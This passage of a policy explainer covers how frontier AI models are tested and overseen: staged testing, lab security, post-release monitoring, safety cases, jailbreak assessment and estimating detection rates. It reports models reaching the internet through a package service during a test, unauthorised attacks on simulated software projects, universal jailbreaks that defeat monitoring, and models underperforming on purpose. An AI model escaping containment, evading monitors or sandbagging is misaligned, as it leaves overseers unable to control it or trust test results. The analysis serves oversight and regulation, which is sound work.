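Both models were already in use outside their developers by then. An earlier test in a simulated internet might have revealed the behaviour, and the developers could have trained against it or warned their testers. But the institute was doing the kind of work a mandatory review would involve. A law requiring many more such tests would also create more opportunities for accidents unless it set rules for the laboratories.

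### Testing earlier and more often

One response is to test a model before its developer uses it internally. OpenAI accepts that a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment. A sensible sequence would start in a sealed environment, then add a few tools, and allow internet access or work on the company's own systems only after the model had done well at the previous stage.

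Testing before internal use would not have been enough to prevent the incident at Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. The laboratory has to be secure before testing begins. In UK AISI's own case, in July, the institute's general security monitoring caught the problem only on the fourth day. UK AISI concluded that staff must justify any internet access, that software should monitor each run and stop it if necessary, and that someone should check that the agent can solve the task in the intended way.

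Repeated testing covers changes to the model and questions that nobody thought to ask the first time. OpenAI says continuing work with government testers can achieve more than a single evaluation before release. UK AISI got the idea for a new test from the July incident, and on September 28 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Requiring one test before each release would leave little room for this kind of learning.

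Monitoring after release catches some of what tests miss. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult evaluations, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught about 95% of the biological cases and 81% of the cyber cases. A serious cyberattack usually takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the system has many chances to catch one. If it missed one exchange in five and each miss were independent, five misses in a row would happen only about three times in 10,000. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because the misses are no longer independent, as the method that gets the first request through also works for the rest. This kind of monitoring doesn't work for models whose weights have been published.

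Regulators could also require a developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI has published templates for parts of such arguments. In one type, the developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and so has to show that the testers tried hard enough to find it. In another, the developer argues that safeguards or a secure environment will contain the danger. The model report in the Code of Practice is already close to a safety case.

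A safety case puts the developer's argument in writing so that a reviewer can challenge its assumptions. In a safety case for its July test, OpenAI would have had to claim that the models couldn't reach the internet because the package service was the only way out. A competent reviewer might have asked what would happen if models chosen for their skill at finding software flaws found one in the service. Because the developer writes the case, and a polished document can hide weak evidence, reviewers need enough access to repeat the important tests.

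### What a pass or a failure justifies

A repeatable failure is strong evidence that a model can do something or that a safeguard can break. Whether it justifies holding back a release depends on how much the failure adds to what attackers already have. Anthropic proposes judging jailbreaks by that measure and by three others: how many kinds of attack they allow, how much work it takes to use them, and how easily someone could find them. Anthropic says the bypass that took Fable 5 off the market would have scored low on the first, but the company isn't neutral when judging a jailbreak of its own model.

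After a serious failure, testers should repeat the original attack and also try related ones. UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that similar jailbreaks often still work after a known one is blocked.

The better a test is at finding dangerous models, the more a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, 4 of 40 new models are dangerous, so each has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. If a test finds 90% of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one, a pass reduces that chance to about 1%. If it finds only 60%, a pass reduces the chance to about 4%.

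Nobody knows the detection rate for real frontier models, but agencies could estimate it by giving their testers models with deliberately hidden abilities. UK AISI has used such an exercise to compare ten ways of catching models that underperform on purpose. Until testers have such figures, a pass justifies releasing the tested version to the users and with the tools that the test covered, while monitoring continues. It doesn't justify calling the model safe or giving it far more freedom inside the company that built it.

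Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the only test results that matter are those showing what the model can do. Those results should come from evaluators who have tried to retrain the model as an attacker would.
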